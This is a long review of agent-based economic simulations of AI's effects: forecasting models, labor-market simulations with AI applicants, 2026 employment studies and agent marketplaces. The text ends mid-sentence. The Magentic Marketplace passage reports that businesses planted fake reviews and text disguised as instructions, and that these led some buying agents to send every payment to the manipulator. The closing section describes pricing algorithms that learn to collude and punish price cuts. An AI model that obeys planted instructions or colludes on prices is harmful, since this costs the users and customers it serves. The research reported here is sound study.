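Until recently, agent-based models of whole economies could reproduce general patterns, such as booms and busts, but could not forecast as well as other models. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces the use of real data in agent-based models to a 1974 model by Bergmann, which fitted American statistics for 1967 to 1970. It calls the model of Austria in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) the most influential so far.

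Poledna and colleagues simulated every person and firm in Austria, including 4.7 million economically active people and 4.1 million inactive ones. They took or calculated most parameters from census data, tax statistics and national accounts. Each quarter, agents predict growth and inflation by extrapolating from the latest values, and re-estimate the rule as new data arrive. Firms then plan production, hire, borrow and sell. To make a forecast, the researchers started the model from the economy's actual state in a given quarter, simulated the next 12 quarters 500 times, and averaged the runs. They repeated this for 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019.

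Poledna and colleagues compared their model's results with those of two standard kinds of model. A vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical model that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the kind central banks commonly use, derives the economy's path from households and firms that plan ahead and markets where supply matches demand. They concluded that their model could compete with both.

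*Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) rebuilt the model for Austria and adapted it to Italy. Its results are similar but less favourable to the model. One of the benchmarks was an AR(1), a formula that predicts a variable only from its previous value. The full-size Austrian model's typical error for GDP was 7.8% smaller than the AR(1)'s over one quarter and 2.9% larger over 12 quarters. Neither difference was statistically significant, and very few of the other differences in the paper were.

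A version with one agent for every 100,000 people or firms also forecast about as well as the full-size one. Di Domenico and colleagues attribute this to how similar the agents are. They all use the same growth forecast, all firms in an industry produce in the same way, and buyers search for sellers without limits of time or distance. For Italy, the model missed the debt crisis of 2011–2013. Its forecast soon returned to the same average path wherever in the business cycle it started.

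Jaraiz simplified further. His model has about 2,000 workers and uses little data beyond one input-output table, which records what each of 64 industries buys from the others. Its forecasts of Austrian growth were off by an average of 1.22 percentage points over nine years, and by only 0.42 points in the five years he classes as free of crisis. But a forecaster doesn't know in advance which years those will be. Its forecasts for Germany were too high by an average of 3.7 points. For France, the model predicted growth of 11.7% in 2017, when the economy grew by 2.4%, and a fall of 9.9% in 2018, when it grew by 1.8%.

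Jaraiz's model and the one by Poledna and colleagues give their agents very different rules, yet both forecast Austria's economy fairly well. Jaraiz concludes that the table accounts for more of this accuracy than the agents' behavior does. If that's right, a good forecast is weak evidence that a model describes behavior correctly. This matters for AI because its effects depend largely on how people and firms respond to it.

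Results from other countries and periods are mixed. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the Austrian model to 38 countries. In its example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, the new version predicts consumption well, but every model it compares fails to predict investment. Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, report that a euro-area version predicts the onset of the Great Recession without an outside shock and beats standard benchmarks. That would be a large advance, but they built the model after economists had discussed the causes of the crises for years.

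### The pandemic recession

During lockdowns, governments announced which businesses had to close, so modelers had the unusual advantage of partly knowing the size and location of the first shock. They still had to work out how it would spread to suppliers and customers. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* cites Pichler and colleagues' forecasting work on the UK's pandemic recession as one case in which such models did as well as standard ones or better.

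Jaraiz's simulation of the pandemic in Austria shows why this can work and where it stops working. For each of 19 months, he entered the share of workers in each industry who could do their jobs. During the first lockdown, hotels and restaurants operated at 2–5% of capacity, and most manufacturing at 70–95%. When restaurants closed, simulated farms and laundries lost orders and laid-off waiters spent less everywhere, though he hadn't programmed any of these knock-on effects separately.

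Simulated GDP fell by 4.6% in the first year, compared with an actual fall of 6.6%. In the second year it rose by 13.5%, almost three times the actual 4.6%. The first year depended mostly on closures and supply links, which Jaraiz had data on, while the recovery depended more on people's choices. Simulated firms rushed to meet demand as soon as the restrictions ended, but real ones faced shortages and uncertain customers. Jaraiz also had an easier test than Pichler and colleagues, because he knew the timetable of the lockdowns when he ran the model.

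### Why AI is harder to forecast

The successful forecasts cover a few months to three years, and over such periods most firms keep producing in much the same way. Jaraiz's model and Poledna and colleagues' model both assume this by requiring a fixed amount of labor, materials and capital for each unit of output. Di Domenico and colleagues note that the Austrian model also holds population and productivity constant, which suits it to the short run.

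AI may change these proportions. Suppose last year's data imply that accounting firms need ten workers for every million euros of output. If AI reduces this to six, the model overstates the labor needed for the same output by two-thirds. Growing demand could offset this reduction, as in the earlier example of clerical jobs, but last year's input-output table can't show whether it will. Researchers who model automation therefore have to simulate the change in tasks as well.

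The data are also poorer. Austria has counted its firms and workers for decades, but no comparable record exists of how companies behave once most of their suppliers use AI agents. Lockdowns came with lists of closed industries, but AI has no set timetable, and its spread depends on prices, laws and what competitors do.

The NASDAQ study is closer to the AI case because it examined a change that the market had not yet experienced. The study was manageable because the exchange had written rules, and the team could observe individual dealers and knew exactly which rule would change. A company that introduces AI bidders into an existing auction may be in a similar position, but a government that wants to know what AI will do to a whole labor market over ten years is not.

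Even on NASDAQ, participants could respond in ways the model didn't include. Outkin lists several: traders can leave, move to another market, discover unforeseen strategies, influence the regulator, or set up their own trading venues. They can do more of this over longer periods.

### Criticisms from mainstream economics

Economists have long objected that agent-based models have too many free parameters. Once modelers drop the assumption that people choose optimally, they can use countless other decision rules, and with enough adjustable numbers they can fit almost any data. Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality". Poledna and colleagues respond by taking parameters from official statistics and testing forecasts on quarters they had not used to set up the model.

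This is a good reply for forecasting, but it is less useful for finding failures in an institution that doesn't exist yet, because there are no later quarters of data to test the model against. The leverage study is more convincing than a model tuned until it fails, because it shows how the result changes across a range of leverage limits, including one at which the fat tails disappear.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same pattern. In earlier models, fat tails came from trend followers, who buy because prices are rising, but in Thurner and colleagues' model they come from forced selling. The NASDAQ model also produces fat tails without explicit herd behavior, and Outkin suggests they may come from traders' memory or the spread. Matching the fat tails in real prices therefore can't show which explanation is right.

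To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where the predictions differ. Thurner and colleagues predict that fat tails grow when leverage limits rise and shrink when they fall. They also point out that real price changes have fat tails even from one minute to the next, and doubt that investors switch strategies that fast. Forced selling can happen at any speed. Both arguments give researchers something to measure, but neither rules out a mixture of causes.

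A related complaint is that modelers choose rules ad hoc. Thurner and colleagues concede that their own central rule, the funds' demand function, is "fairly arbitrary." They describe an alternative in which a fund never sells into a falling market and, if it fails, hands its shares to the bank, which keeps them. This removes the feedback and therefore the systemic risk. Something like this happened when two Bear Stearns funds collapsed and the bank could not find buyers for their assets.

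The model is still useful despite this concession. The choice was arbitrary, but it revealed that the crash depends on forced sales, so regulators should look at what lenders do with collateral.

Di Domenico and colleagues tested the rules of the Austrian model by replacing them one at a time. Firms that repeated last quarter's sales or followed recent sales trends gave about the same forecasts as firms that used the original rule.

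The most fundamental objection is the Lucas critique, which holds that people adjust when the rules change. In the Austrian model, households plan to spend about 94% of their expected income, a figure from the national accounts. If AI made many people fear for their jobs, they might save far more, and the model would not capture the change. Economists responded to Lucas by building models, including DSGE models, in which people's decisions follow from their preferences, constraints and expectations. These foundations are supposed to stay stable, or to change in predictable ways, when policy changes.

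Defenders of agent-based models answer that their agents can learn, but how much they can learn varies widely. Households in the Austrian model re-estimate the numbers in their forecasting rule but never adopt a different kind of rule. Some dealers in the NASDAQ model could develop new strategies, which is a better answer to Lucas, but only within the actions that the program allowed. Equilibrium models have the same problem, because somebody has to specify what people expect from a technology they have never lived with. For exploratory use, the sensible response is to simulate several ways people might adapt and see which lead to failure.

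### Economic world models

In 2026, researchers renewed the attempt to predict what an economy would do under policies that nobody has tried. They borrowed the term "world model" from AI, where it means a system's internal model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) propose six levels of economic world models, from agents that follow fixed rules to simulated economies that researchers continually correct against real data. They surveyed existing work and found most of it at the lower levels. Few systems had validated economic mechanisms or kept matching real data over time.

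Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, built an early version for the United States. They trained neural networks on household surveys from 2014 to 2018 to predict how spending and working hours change with a household's circumstances. They then connected households simulated with these networks to a conventional model of firms, banks and government.

For 2020–2024, the simulated and actual distributions of household spending overlapped by 94.9%. Individual responses were much harder to predict. The error was 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for working hours, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting the average change for every household. A simulated population can therefore resemble the real one as a whole while its members respond to change in the wrong way, and policy experiments depend on those responses.

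The forecasts have a similar weakness. The one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were all within 0.8% of the actual levels, but an error of 0.8% is a sizable part of annual growth of 2% or 3%. The model also missed the contraction of 2020 when it was started in 2014 and run forward without new data.

Mi and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the US government had borrowed heavily early on, raising its debt to 180% of GDP by 2018 instead of about 105%. They compared their model's results with those of Mark Gertler's established life-cycle model. In both models, consumption rose at first and investment fell. But output rose by 0.1% in the new model and fell by 0.5% in Gertler's. Because the borrowing never happened, there is no data to check which result is correct, as Mi and colleagues acknowledge.

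In another experiment, a language model chose tax policies with and without first testing them in the world model. In a scenario with an epidemic, testing raised simulated GDP in 2025 by 10.29%. Mi and colleagues measured this gain in the same simulation that the language model had used to choose its policies. The result therefore shows that it could find policies that do well in the simulation, but not that they would work in the United States. Much of the gain came from households working 15% more hours, and the simulated households are least accurate for changes in working hours.

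### Practices for modelers

These cases suggest some specific practices for anyone who simulates AI's effects on an institution:

- Write down predictions before the change happens, and say what would count as a miss. "Volume will rise by 15% to 600%" is too wide to teach much. "Traders will step ahead of customers' orders more often" is something an exchange can count.
- Run the model with the suspected cause switched off, as Thurner and colleagues did with borrowing. If simulated AI sellers keep prices high, replace them with sellers that follow simple fixed rules and see whether prices fall.
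- Reduce the number of agents and make them more alike. If the result stays the same, the variety and number of agents are not producing it, and the modeler should not present them as the reason to believe it.
- Replace each important behavioral rule with a reasonable alternative, and report the replacements that make the failure disappear. They show what to measure in the real institution.
- Let agents respond to the change in more than one way, including by leaving. A model of AI hiring in which applicants can only rewrite their résumés will miss what happens if they stop applying.
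- Test responses to change separately from averages. A simulated workforce that matches today's wages may still react wrongly when wages fall.
- Judge a policy in a different model from the one used to choose it, preferably one that other people built on different assumptions.

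## Simulated labor markets with AI workers

Measures of AI exposure, such as the Iceberg Index, estimate which skills AI could technically replace. They don't measure what then happens to people who use those skills at work or would have applied for jobs that need them. A dispatcher whose job disappears may find similar work within a month, or may compete for years with thousands of other dispatchers. Researchers have simulated these effects by modeling how workers move between occupations as automation shifts demand, and by letting AI systems apply for jobs alongside people.

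### Workers who can move only to related jobs

del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, model the American labor market as a network of 464 occupations. A link from one occupation to another carries the probability that a worker who leaves the first takes a job in the second. The researchers estimated these probabilities from actual job changes between 2010 and 2017.

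The simulation runs in rounds of about seven weeks, each with four steps:

1. Some workers lose their jobs. A small share of every occupation does so at random, and occupations with more jobs than employers now want lose extra workers.
2. Vacancies open, again at a small random rate everywhere and faster in occupations with fewer jobs than employers want.
3. Every unemployed worker applies for one vacancy left over from earlier rounds.
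4. Each vacancy with applicants goes to one of them at random. A vacancy without applicants stays open.

The network matters in the third step. The probability that a worker from occupation $i$ applies for a job in occupation $j$ is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{v_j A_{ij}}{\sum_l v_l A_{il}}$$

where $v_j$ is the number of vacancies in $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from $i$ to $j$. Each occupation also has a link to itself. Workers therefore tend to apply where there are many vacancies and where people from their occupation have gone before. If nobody has made a particular move, the simulated workers never try it.

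This can raise unemployment even when employers want as many workers as before. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and there are 100 vacancies. If everyone can apply anywhere, some vacancies attract several applicants and others attract none. With $s$ applications for $v$ vacancies, the expected number of hires is approximately

$$v\,(1 - e^{-s/v})$$

which gives 63. Now suppose these people can enter the occupations of only 40 of the vacancies. All 100 applications go to those 40, and the formula gives 37 hires. The other 60 vacancies stay empty.

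To simulate automation, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues change the number of workers that employers want in each occupation but keep the total constant. They assume that people in the remaining jobs work shorter hours, so that every job lost in one occupation reappears in another. The change takes 30 years, but most of it happens over about ten of them. They base the size of the change in each occupation on estimates by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who asked experts whether computers could take over 70 occupations and used machine learning to extend the answers to 702. These estimates describe what is technically possible, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat them as the share of jobs that disappears, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

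When workers are limited in which jobs they can take, unemployment rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% and then falls. If any worker can take any job, it rises only from 4.1% to 4.7%. The limits therefore more than double the increase, from 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

An occupation's own risk of automation poorly predicts what happens to its workers. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides have the same estimated risk, about 0.72, but long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks without work) rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by about 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. Childcare workers have a low risk, but their long-term unemployment rises because people from automated occupations compete for their jobs.

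The bottleneck depends on which occupations are automated. In Frey and Osborne's estimates, related occupations tend to have similar risks, so a worker's usual alternatives disappear along with the worker's own job. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues shuffled the risks at random across the network, the results supported this explanation. They also tried Brynjolfsson and coauthors' estimate of how suitable each occupation is for machine learning. Under that estimate, automation affects most occupations about equally, and total unemployment hardly changed. The 6.7% is therefore useless as a forecast, because it depends on which reasonable estimate of automation is used. The model can still be used to find a condition that makes unemployment worse, which is automation concentrated among occupations whose workers usually move into one another's jobs. Adding links between occupations with similar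 work activities, as a retraining program might, reduced the harm in the model, which suggests a remedy.

The model leaves out wages and assumes that workers can move anywhere in the country. It also keeps the network as it was in 2010–2017, although AI could change it, for example by helping a clerk do work that used to require a bookkeeper's training.

### Estimating the model's parameters

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues set the model's free parameters by matching the relationship between unemployment and vacancies in the United States from 2008 to 2018. An earlier version, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues' *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), gives the resulting rates: in each round, 1.6% of workers lose their jobs at random, and vacancies open equal to 1.2% of jobs. The published version acknowledges that the match may be too close to this one period. A different method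 of calibration changed the exact results but not the overall picture.

In *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026) estimated a range of plausible values, rather than a single best one, for the two random rates and the probability that a worker stays in the same occupation. They ran the model with many different values and trained a neural network to infer the values from the output. As a test, they generated data from the model with the 2021 values and checked whether the network could recover those values.

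In a small artificial market with ten occupations, summarizing the data with standard statistics, such as averages and quantiles, gave wide ranges with about the right level of confidence. Letting a neural network learn its own summary gave narrower ranges that were overconfident. The estimates for the full American network also use learned summaries, so their ranges may be too narrow.

Because the model generated the data, this test shows only that the method can find the parameters if the model is right. Lopes Alves and colleagues had no real job-transition data for comparison, and when they tried to use individual job moves from the full simulation, they ran out of computer memory. The method is still useful for exploration, since an analyst can test a conclusion on many parameter sets that fit the data equally well. Lopes Alves and colleagues drew 100 such sets. Those in which jobs disappeared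 and vacancies opened quickly were more prone to high unemployment.

### AI systems that apply for jobs

In the mobility model, the researchers impose automation from outside as a change in demand. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, instead puts AI systems in the pool of applicants and lets firms decide whom to hire. The simulation has 300 people and 25 firms that each start with eight positions. All agents follow fixed rules, and none uses a language model. Fofanah ran each configuration with 30 seeds and compared each run with AI to the run without AI that used the same seed.

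People have trouble finding vacancies. With $U$ people out of work and $V$ vacancies, they make $0.6\sqrt{UV}$ applications in total per period, so 80 people looking for five vacancies make only 12. Each AI system without a job normally sends five applications per period, and there is always another to take its place. A firm hires the cheapest applicant who is good enough, and prefers a person to an AI system if they cost the same.

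A firm also replaces a person with an AI system if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing. With the human wage set to 1 and the firing cost to 2, replacement is worthwhile only if AI costs less than about 83% of the wage. The firm adds a position if the expected profit from filling it exceeds the cost of advertising it.

Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 70% of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs as much as a person.

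| AI's cost as a share of the human wage | Rise in unemployment (points) | Human jobs lost | Layoffs per run | Positions at all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 12.2 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 20.9 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 22.4 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 27.7 | 0 | 277 |

Without AI, firms have 250 positions on average. When AI is cheap, extra positions are profitable more often, so firms add 62, some of which go to people. When AI costs as much as a human worker, firms add only 27. AI systems do about the same share of the work in both cases (35% and 38%), so people lose more work when firms add fewer positions.

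At parity, firms dismiss nobody, and all the lost jobs come from reduced hiring. People leave their jobs as they normally would, and AI systems take many of the openings because they apply every period, accept any wage and always pass résumé screening. Unemployment rose by 8.5 points even when each AI system could send only one application per period.

When AI costs 70% of the human wage, layoffs cause more than half of the job losses. Fofanah measured their share by raising the cost of firing until no dismissal was worthwhile. People then lost 5.0 jobs instead of 12.2, so layoffs account for the other 7.2. That is more than the roughly four dismissed workers still jobless at the end, because dismissed workers also competed for jobs with everyone else who was looking, and 94% of them found one at some point. A law against dismissals would therefore help in this market when AI is cheap, but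 would do nothing when AI costs as much as a person.

### The elasticity of demand

All of this depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Fofanah's main runs use an elasticity of demand of 2, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. A firm that doubles its output then has to cut its price by 29% to sell it all. With an elasticity of 8, the cut is only 8%, so growth stays profitable for much longer.

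When AI costs 70% of the wage, unemployment rises by 7.2 points at an elasticity of 1.5, 4.1 at 2, 0.7 at 4, and 0.3 at 8. The last effect is too small to distinguish from zero. AI does about a third of the work in every case. If firms cannot change their number of positions, unemployment rises by 23.7 points. Halving or doubling how easily people find vacancies has a smaller effect, keeping the main result between 3.4 and 4.8 points.

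Fofanah varied the cost of AI only at an elasticity of 2. The runs therefore don't show whether cheaper AI would still protect jobs at an elasticity of 1.5, where firms gain less from expanding and layoffs might outweigh the new positions. The lowest cost tested was also 70% of the wage, while AI software may cost a small fraction of a salary. The surprising result that cheap AI displaces fewer people was tested only under a fairly narrow set of conditions.

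The simulated market also has many spare workers. Unemployment is about 32% after AI arrives, so it must be about 28% without AI. Even with so many people looking for work, AI wins many openings at equal cost, partly because the matching rule gives the unemployed few chances to apply. Fofanah changed that rule only for AI costing 70% of the wage, so the equal-cost result still needs the same test. The confidence intervals, such as 8.6 to 9.9 points at equal cost, reflect differences between random seeds, not uncertainty about these rules.

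### A simulation of the wage gap

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, use a language model to choose how 1,000 simulated Chinese workers respond to AI. Each year, an employed worker can learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or leave work. The wage gap is the average wage of the top tenth divided by that of the bottom tenth. Over 30 simulations of five years, it rises from 5.27 to an average of 7.31 with AI and 6.40 without it, so more than half of the increase seen with AI also occurs without it.

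The rest is weak evidence about AI, because the simulation has no firms or vacancies and sets wages by fixed rules. A worker who learns new skills gets a 21% raise, and can get another in later years. Some workers in exposed jobs who stay put take a 25% pay cut. The prompt for workers in highly exposed jobs describes colleagues losing their jobs and constant anxiety, much as the ConnectNet memories described users who chase viral posts. When Hu and colleagues replaced the language model with random choices, the ratio was 5.68 with AI and 5.77 without, not a meaningful difference. Three other language models also produced a widening gap, but from the same prompts. The gap widened even when new skills brought no raise, so the 21% rule can't be the only cause. Hu and colleagues call their results mechanism-based evidence, not a validated forecast. Even that seems too strong, because the study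 can't distinguish a response to AI from a response to alarming text.

### Employment data from 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month through June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6% overall since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

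Young workers are the exception. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others.

Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers exists mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them, not because more of them are leaving, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Base pay has barely changed.

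According to Fortune (2026), critics have blamed interest rates, excessive earlier hiring by technology companies, and remote work. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. Part of the gap also opened before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the pattern and do not claim it proves that AI is the cause. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions other studies that found less hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

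*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in American graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, even when counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. Employment in occupations exposed to AI can fall without raising unemployment, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job may take one in a shop.

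*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

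### Which mechanisms fit the data

Fofanah's parameters are too stylized to compare the sizes of the effects, but the patterns can be compared. In both countries, the change so far has come mainly through hiring. This counts against the simulated case in which cheap AI causes a wave of layoffs, at least as a description of 2026. It fits the cases in which AI costs nearly as much as a person or firing is expensive.

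The age gap also fits an explanation that the simulation leaves out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge found in textbooks while complementing what people learn through experience. Fofanah gives each worker a single skill level, so the model can't represent this difference. The age gap alone can't show which explanation is right, because any fall in hiring hurts people looking for their first job most. Data on experienced workers who change employers would be more useful, since they should have more trouble finding jobs if AI takes openings of every kind, but not if it replaces only textbook knowledge.

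A general fall in turnover is another possibility. When fewer people leave, firms need fewer replacements, so hiring can fall without any loss of jobs. The French decline in both hires and terminations looks partly like this. Lower turnover alone would explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations only if turnover also fell more there. Remote work is also hard to rule out, because jobs people can do remotely are easier to automate, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026). Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to remote work.

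The bottleneck in the mobility model remains largely untested. Stable unemployment among graduates suggests that they haven't faced a severe one, but payroll totals don't show where rejected applicants went. To detect a bottleneck, researchers would have to follow individuals between occupations and look for long unemployment in one part of the network alongside unfilled vacancies in another. They should also check whether occupations with little exposure to AI, such as childcare, face growing competition from outside applicants.

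Researchers can learn little from the data about the elasticity of demand, on which Fofanah's result depends most. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in limited or experimental ways, and 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, firms expected larger gains and a moderate fall in employment, but no significant fall in their prices. If the firms are right, customers will have little reason to buy more, and the expansion that protects jobs in the simulation may be weak. Competition could still force prices down, so researchers need to track the prices and sales of firms that adopt AI, as well as their hiring.

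The early employment data are harder to interpret because AI's effect on unemployment can change over time. In Fofanah's main case, the increase in unemployment peaked at 9.1 percentage points just after AI arrived, fell to 2.9 as firms expanded, and ended at 4.5. A measurement at the peak would have been about twice the lasting effect.

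## Simulated marketplaces of buying, selling and pricing agents

AI systems can buy and sell in a market as well as work in it. When someone asks an AI agent to book a restaurant, the agent chooses between businesses that may have agents of their own. Researchers have simulated such markets to learn which offers buying agents accept and what prices selling agents set when they compete repeatedly. The language models in these simulations mostly represent AI agents rather than people, so the results depend heavily on which models took part.

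### Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe an open-source market that they built at Microsoft. Assistant agents buy for customers, and service agents sell for businesses. A purchase has four steps:

1. The assistant searches a catalog and receives a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It writes to some of them to ask about prices or amenities, and their service agents reply.
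3. Service agents send proposals that list items, quantities and prices.
4. The assistant accepts a proposal by paying for it.

The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. In the larger version of the market, 100 customers face 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as parking, and a purchase that lacks any of them is worthless. The utility of customer $i$ from transaction $j$ is

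$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the price, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer wanted and 0 otherwise. The value $V_i$ is twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 for it at a suitable restaurant gains $12. A customer who pays $9 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

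Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models, running each experiment five times. When the search returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, the proprietary models still did better than a rule that buys the cheapest matching menu without checking amenities, which suggests that asking questions before buying helps.

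### Longer lists and first proposals

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. The market had 300 businesses throughout, and only the list each assistant received grew longer, although they describe the result as a decline with scale. A platform can directly control the length of that list.

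Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its welfare still fell from 1,700 to 1,350, according to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* summary. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a long list writes to more unsuitable businesses, so the early proposals it receives are more likely to be poor. This would do little harm if the assistant waited for more proposals and compared them.

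The assistants received proposals one after another, and every model that could reliably complete purchases usually accepted the first without waiting for the others. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each always did so in at least one of the two markets. GPT-4.1 was the least biased toward the first proposal, but among contractors it chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The order of the search results mattered much less. The leading models chose identical businesses about equally often regardless of their position on the list.

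Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and that speed therefore matters more than quality. The bias clearly favors the first response, but its size is uncertain. GPT-4.1's ratio is only 4.5. The published shares, such as 93.3%, 86.7% and 13.3%, are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 purchases. Moving a single purchase from the first proposal to the third would turn a 14-fold advantage into a 6.5-fold one. The shares are also not evidence that speed beats quality, because a customer who accepts the first of several equally good offers loses nothing. The evidence that haste does harm is that welfare is lower with longer lists, which may have other causes too.

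Some businesses in the simulation wrote descriptions meant to manipulate the assistants, using false credentials, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors, and text disguised as instructions to the assistant. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable only to the most aggressive false instructions. False instructions often led GPT-4o and two of the small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. False credentials and reviews also worked on those two small models.

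### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the whole marketplace with 2026 models, but several studies test parts of it. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, thousands of choices between real New York hotels. Five small or older models chose the first hotel on the list 88–100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to differences between the hotels, though one still chose the first about 81% of the time. Their preferences varied widely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while the small model Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393.

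Kireyev's agents saw all the options at once, while Magentic's assistants could buy before the next proposal arrived. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. Ten models answered questions for which some documents supported a right answer and others a wrong one. When the models had to search and open documents themselves, putting the wrong document first had a detectable effect in nine of them, ranging from 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When they received all the documents in full, the order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten. In the 58 trials where the wrong document came first but Claude Opus 5 also opened the right one, it never adopted the wrong answer. When it didn't open the right one, it adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time. This model's main problem seems to be that it stops searching too early, rather than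 that it compares documents badly.

These were not purchases, and the models saw different amounts of evidence in the two conditions. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still found that AI shoppers strongly preferred the first option, so showing offers together may reduce the bias without removing it. Early offers can also affect prices. In the simulated trading of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced later offers from both buyers and sellers.

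In Magentic's market, neither buyers nor sellers learn from earlier sales. *Toolflation* (2026) let sellers revise their product descriptions in 20 simulated markets for software tools. Sellers based on five 2026 models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, revised them in 77–100% of their turns. A bias in buying agents may therefore do more harm as sellers learn to exploit it.

### How pricing algorithms learn to punish price cuts

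Sellers can also adapt their prices, and pricing software may learn to avoid competition without anyone telling it to. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion, to distinguish it from other ways software can weaken price competition.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated it with Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Two firms sell similar products and set prices at the same time, period after period. Each firm's algorithm can choose among 15 prices and remembers both prices from the previous period. It therefore distinguishes 225 situations and keeps a table with 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. A cell contains $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the present and future profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. After each period, the algorithm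 updates the cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the algorithm has just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\delta$ is the weight on future profit, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random price instead, less and less often over time.

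The algorithms do not communicate and know nothing about demand at the start. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\pi^N$ is a firm's profit under one-shot competition and $\pi^M$ is its profit if both firms act as a single monopolist. The average gain was between 70% and 90%.

High prices may result from collusion or from an algorithm's failure to find a better price. To distinguish the two, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period after both had finished learning. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. This response made the initial cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the algorithms had no memory, and so couldn't respond to a cut, prices stayed close to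 the competitive level. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment, and not just poor learning, keeps prices high.

### One round with numbers

Suppose firms A and B each pay $1 to make a unit and share 100 potential customers. With Calvano and colleagues' standard settings, A sells

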